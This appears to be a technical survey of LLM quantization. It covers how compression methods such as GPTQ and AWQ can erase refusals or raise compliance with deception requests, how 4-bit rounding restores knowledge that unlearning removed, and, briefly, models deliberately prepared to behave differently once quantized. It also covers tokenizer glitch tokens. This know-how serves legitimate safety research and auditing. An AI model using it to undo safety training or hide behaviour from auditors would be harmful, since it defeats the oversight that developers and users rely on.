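GPTQ adjusts later weights to make up for rounding errors in earlier ones. It runs ordinary text through the model to record the inputs X that each layer receives. It then looks for rounded weights Q(W) that keep the layer's output close to what the original weights W produce, by making ‖WX − Q(W)X‖² small. As *REAL-Q* (2026) explains, GPTQ works through the weight matrix column by column, using the inverse of the Hessian matrix to decide how to compensate for each error. Suppose weights are rounded to one decimal place, and the weights 0.34 and 0.12 always receive equal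 inputs. Rounding 0.34 to 0.3 loses 0.04, so the method raises 0.12 to 0.16, which rounds to 0.2. The rounded weights add up to 0.5, which is closer to the original total of 0.46 than the 0.4 from rounding each weight separately. Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022), in *GPTQ*, reported compressing a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours, with very little loss of accuracy.

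AWQ reduces the rounding error in a model's most important weights. *AWQ* (2023) found that keeping just 0.1–1% of a model's weight channels in FP16 greatly improved a 3-bit model, as long as those channels had the largest activations. Mixing two formats is awkward, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a constant before rounding. *Towards Green AI* (2026) notes that this makes their relative rounding error smaller. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, 0.04 becomes 0, but doubling it first gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. Halving the matching input cancels the doubling, so the weight acts as 0.05.

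### Why a few large activations cause trouble

GPTQ and AWQ both leave the activations in 16 bits. Rounding the activations too can make the arithmetic faster, but a few of them are often far larger than the rest, and covering their range makes the rounding too coarse for the small ones. Suppose a layer receives −60, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. At 8 bits, the step between representable values is about 0.47, so the small values become 0.47, −0.47 and 0.94. At 4 bits the step is 7.5, and all three become 0. The large coordinates that Dettmers found in the residual stream are such outliers. If the Adam optimizer causes them, as Anthropic's researchers suspected, then the choice of optimizer affects how well a model works after compression.

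A common remedy is to transform the numbers before rounding them. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the idea as

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X),

where T is any invertible matrix. In exact arithmetic T cancels, but with a good choice of T, both WT and T⁻¹X are easier to round. The SmoothQuant method scales the outliers down and the matching weights up. QuaRot uses a rotation, which spreads each outlier over many coordinates. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, an even spread would turn a single value of 60 into contributions of about 0.9 to each.

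Wee and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 7.2 to 118 with rounding to nearest and to 61 with GPTQ, but only to 8.8 with QuaRot.

Scaling does not always work. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, found that Gemma 7B produced only irrelevant or invalid text after 8-bit SmoothQuant, probably because of sudden spikes in its activations. On two tests of harmful requests, the automatic graders counted all of its responses as harmful, so a high rate of harmful responses on such tests can reflect incoherent output rather than a loss of refusals.

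### How a stable score can hide changed answers

Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its average score with the original's, but this can miss changes in individual answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

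Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A smaller gap is easier to reverse, so rounding the weights changes wrong answers more easily. With one 4-bit method, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

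Suppose the original model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right. At these rates, about 33 right answers become wrong and about 46 wrong answers change. If 20 of those 46 become right, the score falls by only 1.3 points, although 53 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues argued that flips can reveal damage that accuracy misses, but the evidence was mixed. When GPT-4 graded longer conversations on a ten-point scale, the score of Llama 2 70B fell from 7.4 to 7.0 with the same 4-bit method, while that of Llama 2 13B rose from 6.5 to 6.8.

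Later studies have clarified what flips can and can't measure. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, pointed out that answers also flip without compression. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy (points) | Standard error | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command, run again | +0.02 | 0.07 | 1.3% |
| Different type of GPU | +0.14 | 0.10 | 2.7% |
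| Weights and activations in 8-bit floating point | +0.04 | 0.19 | 8.7% |
| KV cache and attention in 8-bit floating point | −0.79 | 0.19 | 9.0% |
| Weights in 4-bit integers | −1.73 | 0.22 | 12.6% |

Two of the 8-bit versions had almost the same number of flips, but only one was clearly less accurate. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether flips go mostly in one direction. If p is the share of answers that flip and the two models are equally good, the standard error of the difference in accuracy over N questions is

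√(p/N).

For the compressed KV cache, the standard error is √(0.09/25,282), or 0.19 points, so a loss of 0.79 points is more than four standard errors. Treating the two scores as independent would more than double the standard error and could hide a real loss. So accuracy is more informative than Dutta and colleagues suggested, if researchers compare the models question by question.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction with the formula

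new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N,

where V is the number of flips and f the share that are improvements. With 100 flips in 1,000 questions, the score stays the same if f is 50% and falls by 2 points if f is 40%. They tested 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model and 41 of the coding model Devstral. Among the versions closest to the originals, a larger KL divergence from the original meant more flips but did not reliably mean a lower score.

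A model's probabilities can also change a lot with little effect on its score. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, compressed the 7-billion-parameter model Teuken to 4 bits. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.8% of its answers flipped. But turning the original model's next-token distribution into the compressed model's would mean moving 56% of the probability. However, this figure covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens unrelated to the answer options.

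According to earlier work cited in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), rounding mostly changes answers that the model gave with low confidence. Changing the batch size or GPU also mostly affects these answers, but quantization disturbs the logits more, so it can also change an answer when the gap between the top logits is wider.

### When refusals disappear but text quality holds

On knowledge tests, the flips look much like random noise. Compression would be more worrying if it consistently pushed one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, in one direction. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format across six models. The formats were 4-bit AWQ, 4-bit GPTQ and a range of GGUF formats, which are popular for running models on home computers.

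In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while text quality improved or fell by less than 2 points. Kadadekar measured quality mainly with BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference text.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
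| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The 8-bit format changed refusals by at most 2.6 points, as scored by an AI judge, and the most common 4-bit GGUF format changed them by at most 2.7. But AWQ and GPTQ, also at 4 bits, changed them by as much as 57 and 51 points on the same measure, so the number of bits cannot explain the losses by itself. One possible reason is that this GGUF format keeps sensitive parts of the model, such as attention layers, at higher precision, as Qamar and colleagues describe. Another is that AWQ and GPTQ preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary sample text, which may contain few refusals.

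Software could also explain part of the gap, because the GGUF versions ran in a different program from the AWQ and GPTQ versions. If the programs formatted prompts differently, that alone could change refusals. The large rise in BERTScore for Llama 3.2 1B is suspicious because rounding the weights should not make a model's text much better.

The study has other limits. It tested only models of up to about 7 billion parameters on short exchanges in English, and Kadadekar worked alone. AI models judged the responses, although a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 90% of them and left all nine cases classified as before. The results still show that a good quality score can't replace a safety test, but the sizes of the largest falls need confirmation.

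### Deception, truthfulness and sampling error

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared several behaviours in one model, Qwen3-4B, with 300 questions per test. An AI judge graded every test in the table except TruthfulQA, which is multiple-choice. Treating the two versions' results as independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/300 + p₂(1 − p₂)/300).

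| Test of Qwen3-4B | BF16 | INT4 | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with requests to deceive | 42.67% | 53.67% | +11.00 | 4.1 |
| Complies with other harmful requests | 14.67% | 19.00% | +4.33 | 3.0 |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.33% | 82.33% | −1.00 | 3.1 |
| Handles ordinary user requests | 66.00% | 57.67% | −8.33 | 4.0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 51.47% | 51.86% | +0.39 | at most 4.1 |

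The rise in deception is probably real, at 2.7 standard errors, but its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 19 points. It is also the largest of 12 changes on the judged tests (four tests in three compressed formats). If compression had no effect and the 12 results were independent, at least one change this large would occur about 8% of the time. Both versions answered the same questions, so the true standard error may be smaller. If a fifth of the verdicts flipped, Kübler and colleagues' formula would give a standard error of 2.6 points.

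Given the sampling error, the 0.39-point change in truthfulness is also compatible with a real rise or fall of several points. At 8 bits, deception rose by 4.33 points, about one standard error, which is little evidence for or against a real change.

### Does moderate quantization always weaken safety?

Other studies have found no loss of safety, or even an improvement. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites evidence that 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness. Al Hakim and colleagues review similar findings, including one that moderate quantization may make models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training). Another study found that compressed models better resisted attacks designed for a different model but were easier to attack directly.

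Al Hakim and colleagues' own results for English are mostly reassuring. With AWQ, the share of harmful responses to 939 dangerous requests went from 6.1% to 6.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.2% to 3.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. Neither the AWQ nor the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5 7B is among Kadadekar's nine cases. The largest losses in that study were in much smaller models, so size may explain some of the disagreement.

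Changes were larger in languages other than English. After quantization with GPTQ, the share of safe responses from Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 87% in English but fell from 81% to 74% in Korean and from 81% to 72% in Arabic. Developers usually do less safety training in these languages, so a smaller change to the model may be enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

The evidence on social bias is less consistent. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B became slightly less fair overall under every method, while Qwen2.5 7B often improved. FP8 and LLM.int8(), the two methods that choose a new rounding step for each input, generally stayed closest to the original model. Both also use 8 bits, so their advantage over AWQ and GPTQ may come partly from the extra precision.

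### General damage or selective loss?

A quantized model may refuse fewer harmful requests because quantization has damaged its abilities in general, not just its safety training. Agnihotri and colleagues found this in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78% at INT4. Its score on a coding test fell from 41% to 9%, and the share of its responses to harmful requests that were highly repetitive rose from 3% to 42%. Kadadekar found a similar collapse of both quality and safety in the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B.

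The larger Qwen3-4B is harder to classify. It still followed explicit instructions, which suggests that the change was specific to deception. But it also handled ordinary requests less well, so a general loss of judgement could explain both that decline and the change in deception.

The best evidence for selective loss comes from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026), which compressed the KV cache rather than the weights in 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused before, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama 3.1 showed the reverse pattern at 3 bits, losing only 1.7% of its refusals while its perplexity rose to 31. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusals collapsed at 6 bits, but so did general performance, with perplexity rising to about 1,800 times its original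 level.

At 2 bits, the model Yi 9B refused 85% of harmless requests, up from 2%, and complied with 55% of the harmful ones it had refused before. It had largely lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Xu and colleagues trace some of the selective losses to outliers. Suppose a layer rounds all its channels with the same step, and the largest channel has a range of 60. With 4 bits, the step is 60/15 = 4. A channel whose values span only 4 is rounded to one or two distinct values, and any information it carried about whether to refuse is mostly lost. Perplexity may hardly change, because it averages over all the model's predictions.

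To test this explanation, they gave each channel its own step and calculated

1 − (refusals lost with separate steps) / (refusals lost with one shared step).

At Mistral 7B's most sensitive layer, the result was 77%, so separate steps prevented most of the loss. They helped much less in some other models, which suggests that refusal in those models depends on the outlier channels themselves or on many layers at once.

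The spacing of the available values matters as well as their number. With uniformly spaced 8-bit values, Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.2% of its refusals. It lost 7.1% with an 8-bit floating-point format that has three fraction bits and 30.3% with one that has two. The small changes Kadadekar found with 8-bit weights therefore do not show that every 8-bit format is safe.

Kadadekar also looked inside the models for a mechanism. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of versions that kept their refusals. The internal direction associated with refusal barely moved in any version. Neither measurement could therefore be used to predict which models would become unsafe.

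### Compression that protects chosen behaviour

If developers know which parts of a model a behaviour depends on, they can store those parts at higher precision. Xu and colleagues store the most sensitive layers of the KV cache in FP16, use separate step sizes for small groups of channels, or combine the two. They use a set of short tests to determine which remedy a model needs. These remedies restored up to 97% of the lost refusals without retraining.

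Al Hakim and colleagues apply a similar idea to weights. They give each weight θ a safety score,

S(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β I_gen(θ),

where I is the average squared gradient of the loss on safety examples or general text, and β sets the balance between them. A weight scores highly if changing it would affect safety much more than general ability. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-scoring weights in FP16 and compress the rest with AWQ.

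In the main test, 60% of the weights stayed in FP16 and the rest were stored in 4 bits. That averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which gives up most of the memory saving. Keeping only 20% in FP16 would lower the average to 6.4 bits. With Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 20% still reduced harmful responses in English from 6.1% to 4.8%, but the score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, fell by 2.7 points.

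Some of the improvements go far beyond preserving the original model's behaviour. With 60% of the weights protected, the share of Llama's Korean responses that were safe rose from 15% in the original model to 66%. Keeping weights unchanged can't cause such a rise, so rounding the other weights must have changed the model's behaviour, in this case for the better.

Wee and colleagues instead change what the compression method tries to preserve. Safety training usually starts from a pretrained model that has not learned to refuse, and rounding may partly undo that training, much as it can bring back knowledge that a model was trained to forget. They therefore choose the transformation T to minimize

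KL(tuned ‖ compressed) − 0.75 · KL(pretrained ‖ compressed).

The first term keeps the compressed model close to the safety-tuned one, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained one. The first term covers only the 500 tokens to which the tuned model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers only the 500 on which the tuned and pretrained models differ most. With weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench with this method, compared with 57.5% with the best existing method and 62.6% before compression.

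That test may not measure refusal well. When Al Hakim and colleagues compressed the same model with GPTQ, its SafetyBench score fell from 77% to 35%, but its rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Wee and colleagues' method may preserve refusals too, but a multiple-choice score is weak evidence that it does.

Developers can also train a model with the rounding already in place, which is called quantization-aware training. The network computes with Q(w), and the optimizer updates a master copy of w, as in BF16 training. Rounding is a staircase function, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning. Developers usually treat the derivative as 1 during backpropagation so that the weights can adapt to the rounding.

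Quantization-aware training helps preserve the abilities that its training data covers, but not necessarily anything else. Al Hakim and colleagues cite two studies in which it weakened safety more than compressing the model after training did. The extra training may be responsible, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The order of the steps may therefore matter. If developers do the safety training and testing in the low-bit format that they release, no later rounding can undo the result. Some models are already released in such a format, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, which Kübler and colleagues describe as natively 4-bit.

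## Why can quantization bring back knowledge a model was trained to forget?

Developers sometimes need a trained model to forget something, such as a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted book. The surest way is to retrain the model without that material, but this usually takes too much computation. Unlearning instead uses a short round of further training meant to remove the knowledge from the existing model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first posted in October 2024, that much of this knowledge can return after quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision, in this case 4 bits each.

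### How much came back

Zhang and colleagues tested six methods, built from two basic ones. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but eases off as the model moves away from its original predictions. Either can ruin a model, so developers usually minimize a combined loss,

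L = L_forget + α L_retain,

where L_forget falls as the model forgets, L_retain rises as it gets worse on material it should keep, and α sets the balance. The researchers ran each basic method alone and with two versions of the second term. One version (GDR) continues ordinary training on the material to keep, and the other (KLR) holds the model's predictions on that material close to the original ones.

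The models had 7 billion parameters and had learned either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. In one test, the model had to continue a passage from its opening and was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely its continuation matched the real text.

| Match with the text of the novels | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Model trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
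| Gradient ascent + GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's usefulness left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. Each percentage is the unlearned model's score divided by the original model's score at the same precision. For gradient ascent with KLR, this gives 13.0/99.8, or 13%, at full precision and 75.6/85.3, or 89%, at 4 bits. Dividing the 4-bit score by the original model's full-precision score would give only 76%, because quantization lowers the original model's score too.

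A score of 13 is not evidence of leftover knowledge, since a model that never saw the novels scores 14.3. That model's score hardly changes at 4 bits, so rounding does not itself produce the text. Using 13.6 as the floor, the share of the memorized text that returned is

(75.6 − 13.6) / (85.3 − 13.6) ≈ 86%.

On the news data, the more elaborate compression methods GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as rounding to nearest. Scores after gradient ascent alone stayed at zero in every format, but only because the model could no longer answer questions about anything, including the material it should have kept. Quantization restored less of the forgotten knowledge on another benchmark, about famous people. After gradient ascent, the score on questions about them rose from 27.6 to 49.3 at 4 bits, compared with 76.4 for the original model at full precision.

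### Why small updates round back

Unlearning changes the weights very little. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about a thirtieth of the peak rate in the original training of Llama 3 8B, and the retention term also discourages large changes.

The paper's example of rounding uses a group of weights whose largest value is 200, far larger than in a real model. The step between stored values is 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128 = 1.5625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, the stored value goes from 3.125 to 4.6875. If 4-bit rounding removes the change to nearly every weight, the compressed unlearned model is almost the same as the compressed original.

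Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed 12.5, half a step, to show up at 4 bits. This is true only of a weight in the middle of its rounding interval. A weight that moves from 12.4 to 12.6 crosses a boundary, and its stored value jumps from 0 to 25, while one that moves from −12 to 12 stays at 0. If the weights are evenly spread, a change of size δ crosses a boundary with a probability of about

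P ≈ |δ| / Δ,

where Δ is the step and δ is smaller than Δ. A change of 2 has an 8% chance of crossing at 4 bits, and at 8 bits it always crosses, because it is larger than the step.

A weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a whole step Δ, so the average change after rounding is (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, the same as before. Rounding therefore keeps the update on average, but replaces small shifts in many weights with large jumps in a few. Experiments show that the forgotten knowledge often returns after rounding, though the arithmetic alone doesn't explain why.

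In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) counted how many weights crossed a rounding boundary in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after gradient ascent with GDR on the news data. The weights had changed by about 0.00003 on average, and 83% had not changed at all, probably because BF16 had already rounded their updates away. With a separate rounding step for each weight matrix, about 1% of weights had a different rounded value at 8 bits and only 0.06% at 4 bits. Common compression formats preserve more changes because each small group of weights has its own step. In a group whose largest weight is 0.08, the 4-bit step is 0.01, and a change of average size has a 0.3% chance of crossing a rounding boundary.

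Mishra and Mehreen also give a formal condition for the failure. If θ are the n original weights and θ′ the unlearned ones, knowledge should return when

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[Q(θᵢ) ≠ Q(θ′ᵢ)] < ε,

that is, when the share of weights with a different rounded value is below some small ε. This is better than the half-step rule because it compares the rounded values directly. But they do not determine how small ε must be, and even 0.06% of 7 billion weights is about 4 million, each of which has moved by a full step. They also argue that the condition holds if most changes are smaller than half a step, which repeats the earlier mistake.

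### Unlearning that survives

If the updates are too small, larger ones should help. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients for forgetting. For NPO with GDR, the 4-bit model's score on the novels fell from 66.0 to 0.0, but the score on the material it was meant to keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2.

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had more success. Its method changes one matrix in each of a few neighbouring layers, chosen because tests suggest that those layers store facts. It pushes the model's internal vectors for the unwanted material away from their original directions, and filters out the part of each update that would most affect the material to keep. Under Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the forgetting largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. Concentrating the update in a few matrices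 probably makes the individual changes larger. At full precision, unlearning lowered the score on retained material from 67.0 to 62.0 for the books and from 55.0 to 53.1 for the news. However, the model scored 0.3 on questions about the forgotten news articles, while a model that had never seen them scored 33.3. KUDA seems to have disrupted the model's answers on the subject without making it behave like a model that had never seen the articles.

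*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports little memorization after 4-bit rounding on the same two datasets. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) update only selected layers. They report that 5.6% of the updated weights moved by at least half a 4-bit step, compared with 0.7–0.9% for methods that update the whole model. But they also report a median change of 1.18 half-steps for their method, which would mean that more than half the weights moved by at least half a step, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

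Mishra and Mehreen's remedy barely works. During unlearning, it penalizes the model when its logits for forgotten examples differ from the original model's by less than 0.5. At 4 bits, the match with the news text was 24.4 without the penalty and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings. This is probably because thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit without moving many weights across a quantization boundary.

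Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tried low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. This method freezes a weight matrix W and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

Here r is the number of columns in B and α is a scaling constant. Adapters tolerate higher learning rates, so the updates can be larger. The researchers merged the adapters into the model before rounding it to 4 bits. For NPO with GDR on the novels, rounding slightly lowered both the match with the text, from 22.7 to 20.3, and the score on retained material, from 59.7 to 58.1.

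But they also saw almost no knowledge return after ordinary unlearning, without adapters. With gradient ascent and KLR, the match with the novels was 0.0 both before and after 4-bit rounding, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that it rose from 13.0 to 75.6. The two teams used different base models for the books and chose their own retention weights. Recovery evidently depends on such details, so we can't assume that the average of 83% is typical of unlearning in general.

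### Why recovery can disappear in a merged model

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) reported a result that seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. They used adapters to make a Llama 3 8B model forget 400 questions and answers about invented authors. During training, they kept the base model fixed in a 4-bit format and the adapter in BF16. They then either simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits, or merged it into the base model and compressed the merged model with standard 4-bit software.

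| Accuracy on forgotten questions | Separate adapter, BF16 | Adapter rounded to 4 bits | Merged model, BF16 | Merged model, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 0.9% |

Forgotten knowledge seemed to return after rounding the adapter but not after compressing the merged model. Zhang and colleagues, however, had recovered such knowledge by compressing whole models.

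The adapter result involves a different mechanism. The adapter contains only the update, so rounding it distorts the update without changing the base weights. In a merged model, each weight is the sum of its original value and the update, and that sum can round to the same value as the original weight. The merged models are therefore the fairer comparison with Zhang and colleagues' models. The merged models' updates may have survived because adapter training made larger changes, as Abitante and colleagues propose. Khan and Sohel also used a learning rate five times Zhang and colleagues', and the models, data and 4-bit formats differed. To find the cause, researchers would have to train the same model to forget the same material with and without adapters, quantize both results in the same way and count the weights that cross a rounding boundary.

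Khan and Sohel offer another explanation, that their 4-bit format shrinks the adapter's contribution. That should weaken the forgetting and raise accuracy on the forgotten questions, but accuracy fell. They report only accuracy on those questions for the merged models, so some of the fall could be general damage from compression.

Their simulation of 8-bit rounding is also doubtful. It gave 0% accuracy for every method, even NPO, which had hardly forgotten anything and answered 63.6% of the questions correctly before rounding. Rounding to 8 bits normally has little effect, so the simulation probably broke the models. Zhang and colleagues' results are better evidence that 8-bit compression does little to restore knowledge.

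### Must a model give up usefulness to forget robustly?

Khan and Sohel claim that no method they tested could meet three conditions together: at most 5% accuracy on forgotten questions at full precision, at most 5% after 4-bit rounding of the adapter, and at least 50% on the questions to keep. But one of their own runs met all three. They ran SalUn, a method that updates only the most influential weights, three times with its originally published settings. One run scored 1.3%, 4.4% and 56.4%, and the other two missed only the 4-bit condition, with 5.5% and 5.6%.

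They also developed a method that simulates rounding during training. It met both forgetting conditions in all three runs, but the model's accuracy on the questions it was still meant to answer was only about 4.6%, so it had lost nearly all the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

A mathematical argument accompanies the claim. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on the forgotten material by M while moving the weights a distance of at most ρ. If L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, the slope at the end must be at least

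κ ≥ M/ρ − Lρ.

A large rise over a short distance needs a steep slope, where a small rounding error could undo much of the rise, but only if the error points downhill. Khan and Sohel treat the largest possible effect of rounding as a guaranteed minimum, so they show that recovery is possible, not that it is unavoidable.

Small updates help keep a model useful, but rounding easily erases them. Zhang and colleagues' larger updates made the model less useful. KUDA kept most of the model's usefulness, however, so the loss depends a good deal on where and how a method changes the weights.

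### Was the knowledge ever removed?

Unlearning may have stopped the model from expressing the knowledge without removing it. Alternatively, the full-precision network may have lost the ability to produce the text, and rounding may have restored an earlier network that still had that ability.

Rounding uses only the weights left after unlearning, not the novels, so if the compressed model can recite the novels, those weights must still have contained the information. But this could mean only that the weights were still close to their original values. The full-precision network may have had no part that could use the information.

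Zhang and colleagues' scores on the material the model was meant to keep suggest that rounding does restore the model from before unlearning. After gradient ascent with KLR on the news data, this score was 23.1 at full precision and 45.8 at 4 bits, close to the compressed original's 48.2. Quantization normally makes a model worse, but here it also repaired accidental damage from unlearning, as we would expect if most weights had returned to the original's rounded values.

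Khan and Sohel's results give some support to the other explanation. They trained the gradient-ascent model for 50 steps on 200 general instruction-following examples, and its accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 43.6%. Those questions are about invented authors, so the examples could hardly have taught the model about them. However, Khan and Sohel do not report how a model that never learned about these authors would score, so some of the rise may only be due to the model recovering its general ability to write plausible answers.

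Researchers could test these explanations by adding random errors to the unlearned weights, as large as the rounding errors but unrelated to the rounding grid. If the knowledge returned, unlearning had probably left it in place and only weakly suppressed it. If only real rounding brought it back, closeness to the original weights would be the better explanation. Researchers could also compare the compressed unlearned model with the compressed original on unrelated text. If rounding restores the original model, the two should make nearly the same predictions. A third test is to train a simple classifier to read the forgotten facts from the activations of the full-precision unlearned model, using a model that never saw the material as a control. The answer may differ between unlearning methods.

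Whichever explanation is right, testing an unlearned model only in BF16 does not show that a 4-bit copy has also forgotten. This matters most for models with public weights, because the developer cannot control how users compress them. Someone can also deliberately prepare a model to behave differently once it is quantized, so auditors need to test the compressed versions that people will use.

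## How does the way text is split into tokens change behaviour?

Number formats, batch sizes and compression affect a model's calculations, while the tokenizer determines which numbers those calculations start from. This section first describes how tokenizers change behaviour, then considers whether the tokenizer is an implementation detail.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). As Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts*, BPE starts with single characters (or, in practice, bytes) and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a collection of text. It adds the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, then repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

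Suppose the collection contains "sing" four times, "ring" three times and "sin" twice.

| Merge | Most common pair | Count | New token | The words now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 9 | in | s·in·g, r·in·g, s·in |
| 2 | in + g | 7 | ing | s·ing, r·ing, s·in |
| 3 | s + ing | 4 | sing | sing, r·ing, s·in |
| 4 | r + ing | 3 | ring | sing, ring, s·in |
| 5 | s + in | 2 | sin | sing, ring, sin |

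The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "singing" becomes "sing" and "ing". If the letters g, i, n, r and s have the numbers 0 to 4 and the new tokens have 5 to 9, the model receives 7 and 6. It uses each number only to look up a vector in a table. The number 7 doesn't show that "sing" has four letters or ends in g, so the model can learn this only from its training text.

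Different companies build different vocabularies. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude but five for Gemini or Grok. Most tokenizers also attach a space to the word that follows it, so " sing" and "sing" can be different tokens.

After the fifth merge in the example, "in" and "ing" are still in the vocabulary, but none of the nine words is split into tokens that include either one, because later merges combined them into larger tokens. A model trained on these words would get no training on either token, but a user could produce one by typing "singing".

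### The discovery of glitch tokens

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins grouped the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by their vectors. Strange strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" kept appearing near the centres of the groups, and were among the tokens closest to the average of all the vectors. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that ChatGPT could not repeat many of these strings. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to other strange tokens with evasions or insults.

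They then tested the whole vocabulary and found 374 tokens that the models failed to repeat. About 241 were fragments of ordinary words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 or so were stranger, and people now call them glitch tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the tokenizer on scraped web pages but trained the models on more carefully selected text. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) gives a likely example of this mismatch. GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The token may come from the Reddit user davidjl123, who posted 163,477 times in a forum where people count upwards together. That many posts could make the name common enough to become a token, but it would hardly ever appear in training text that left those posts out.

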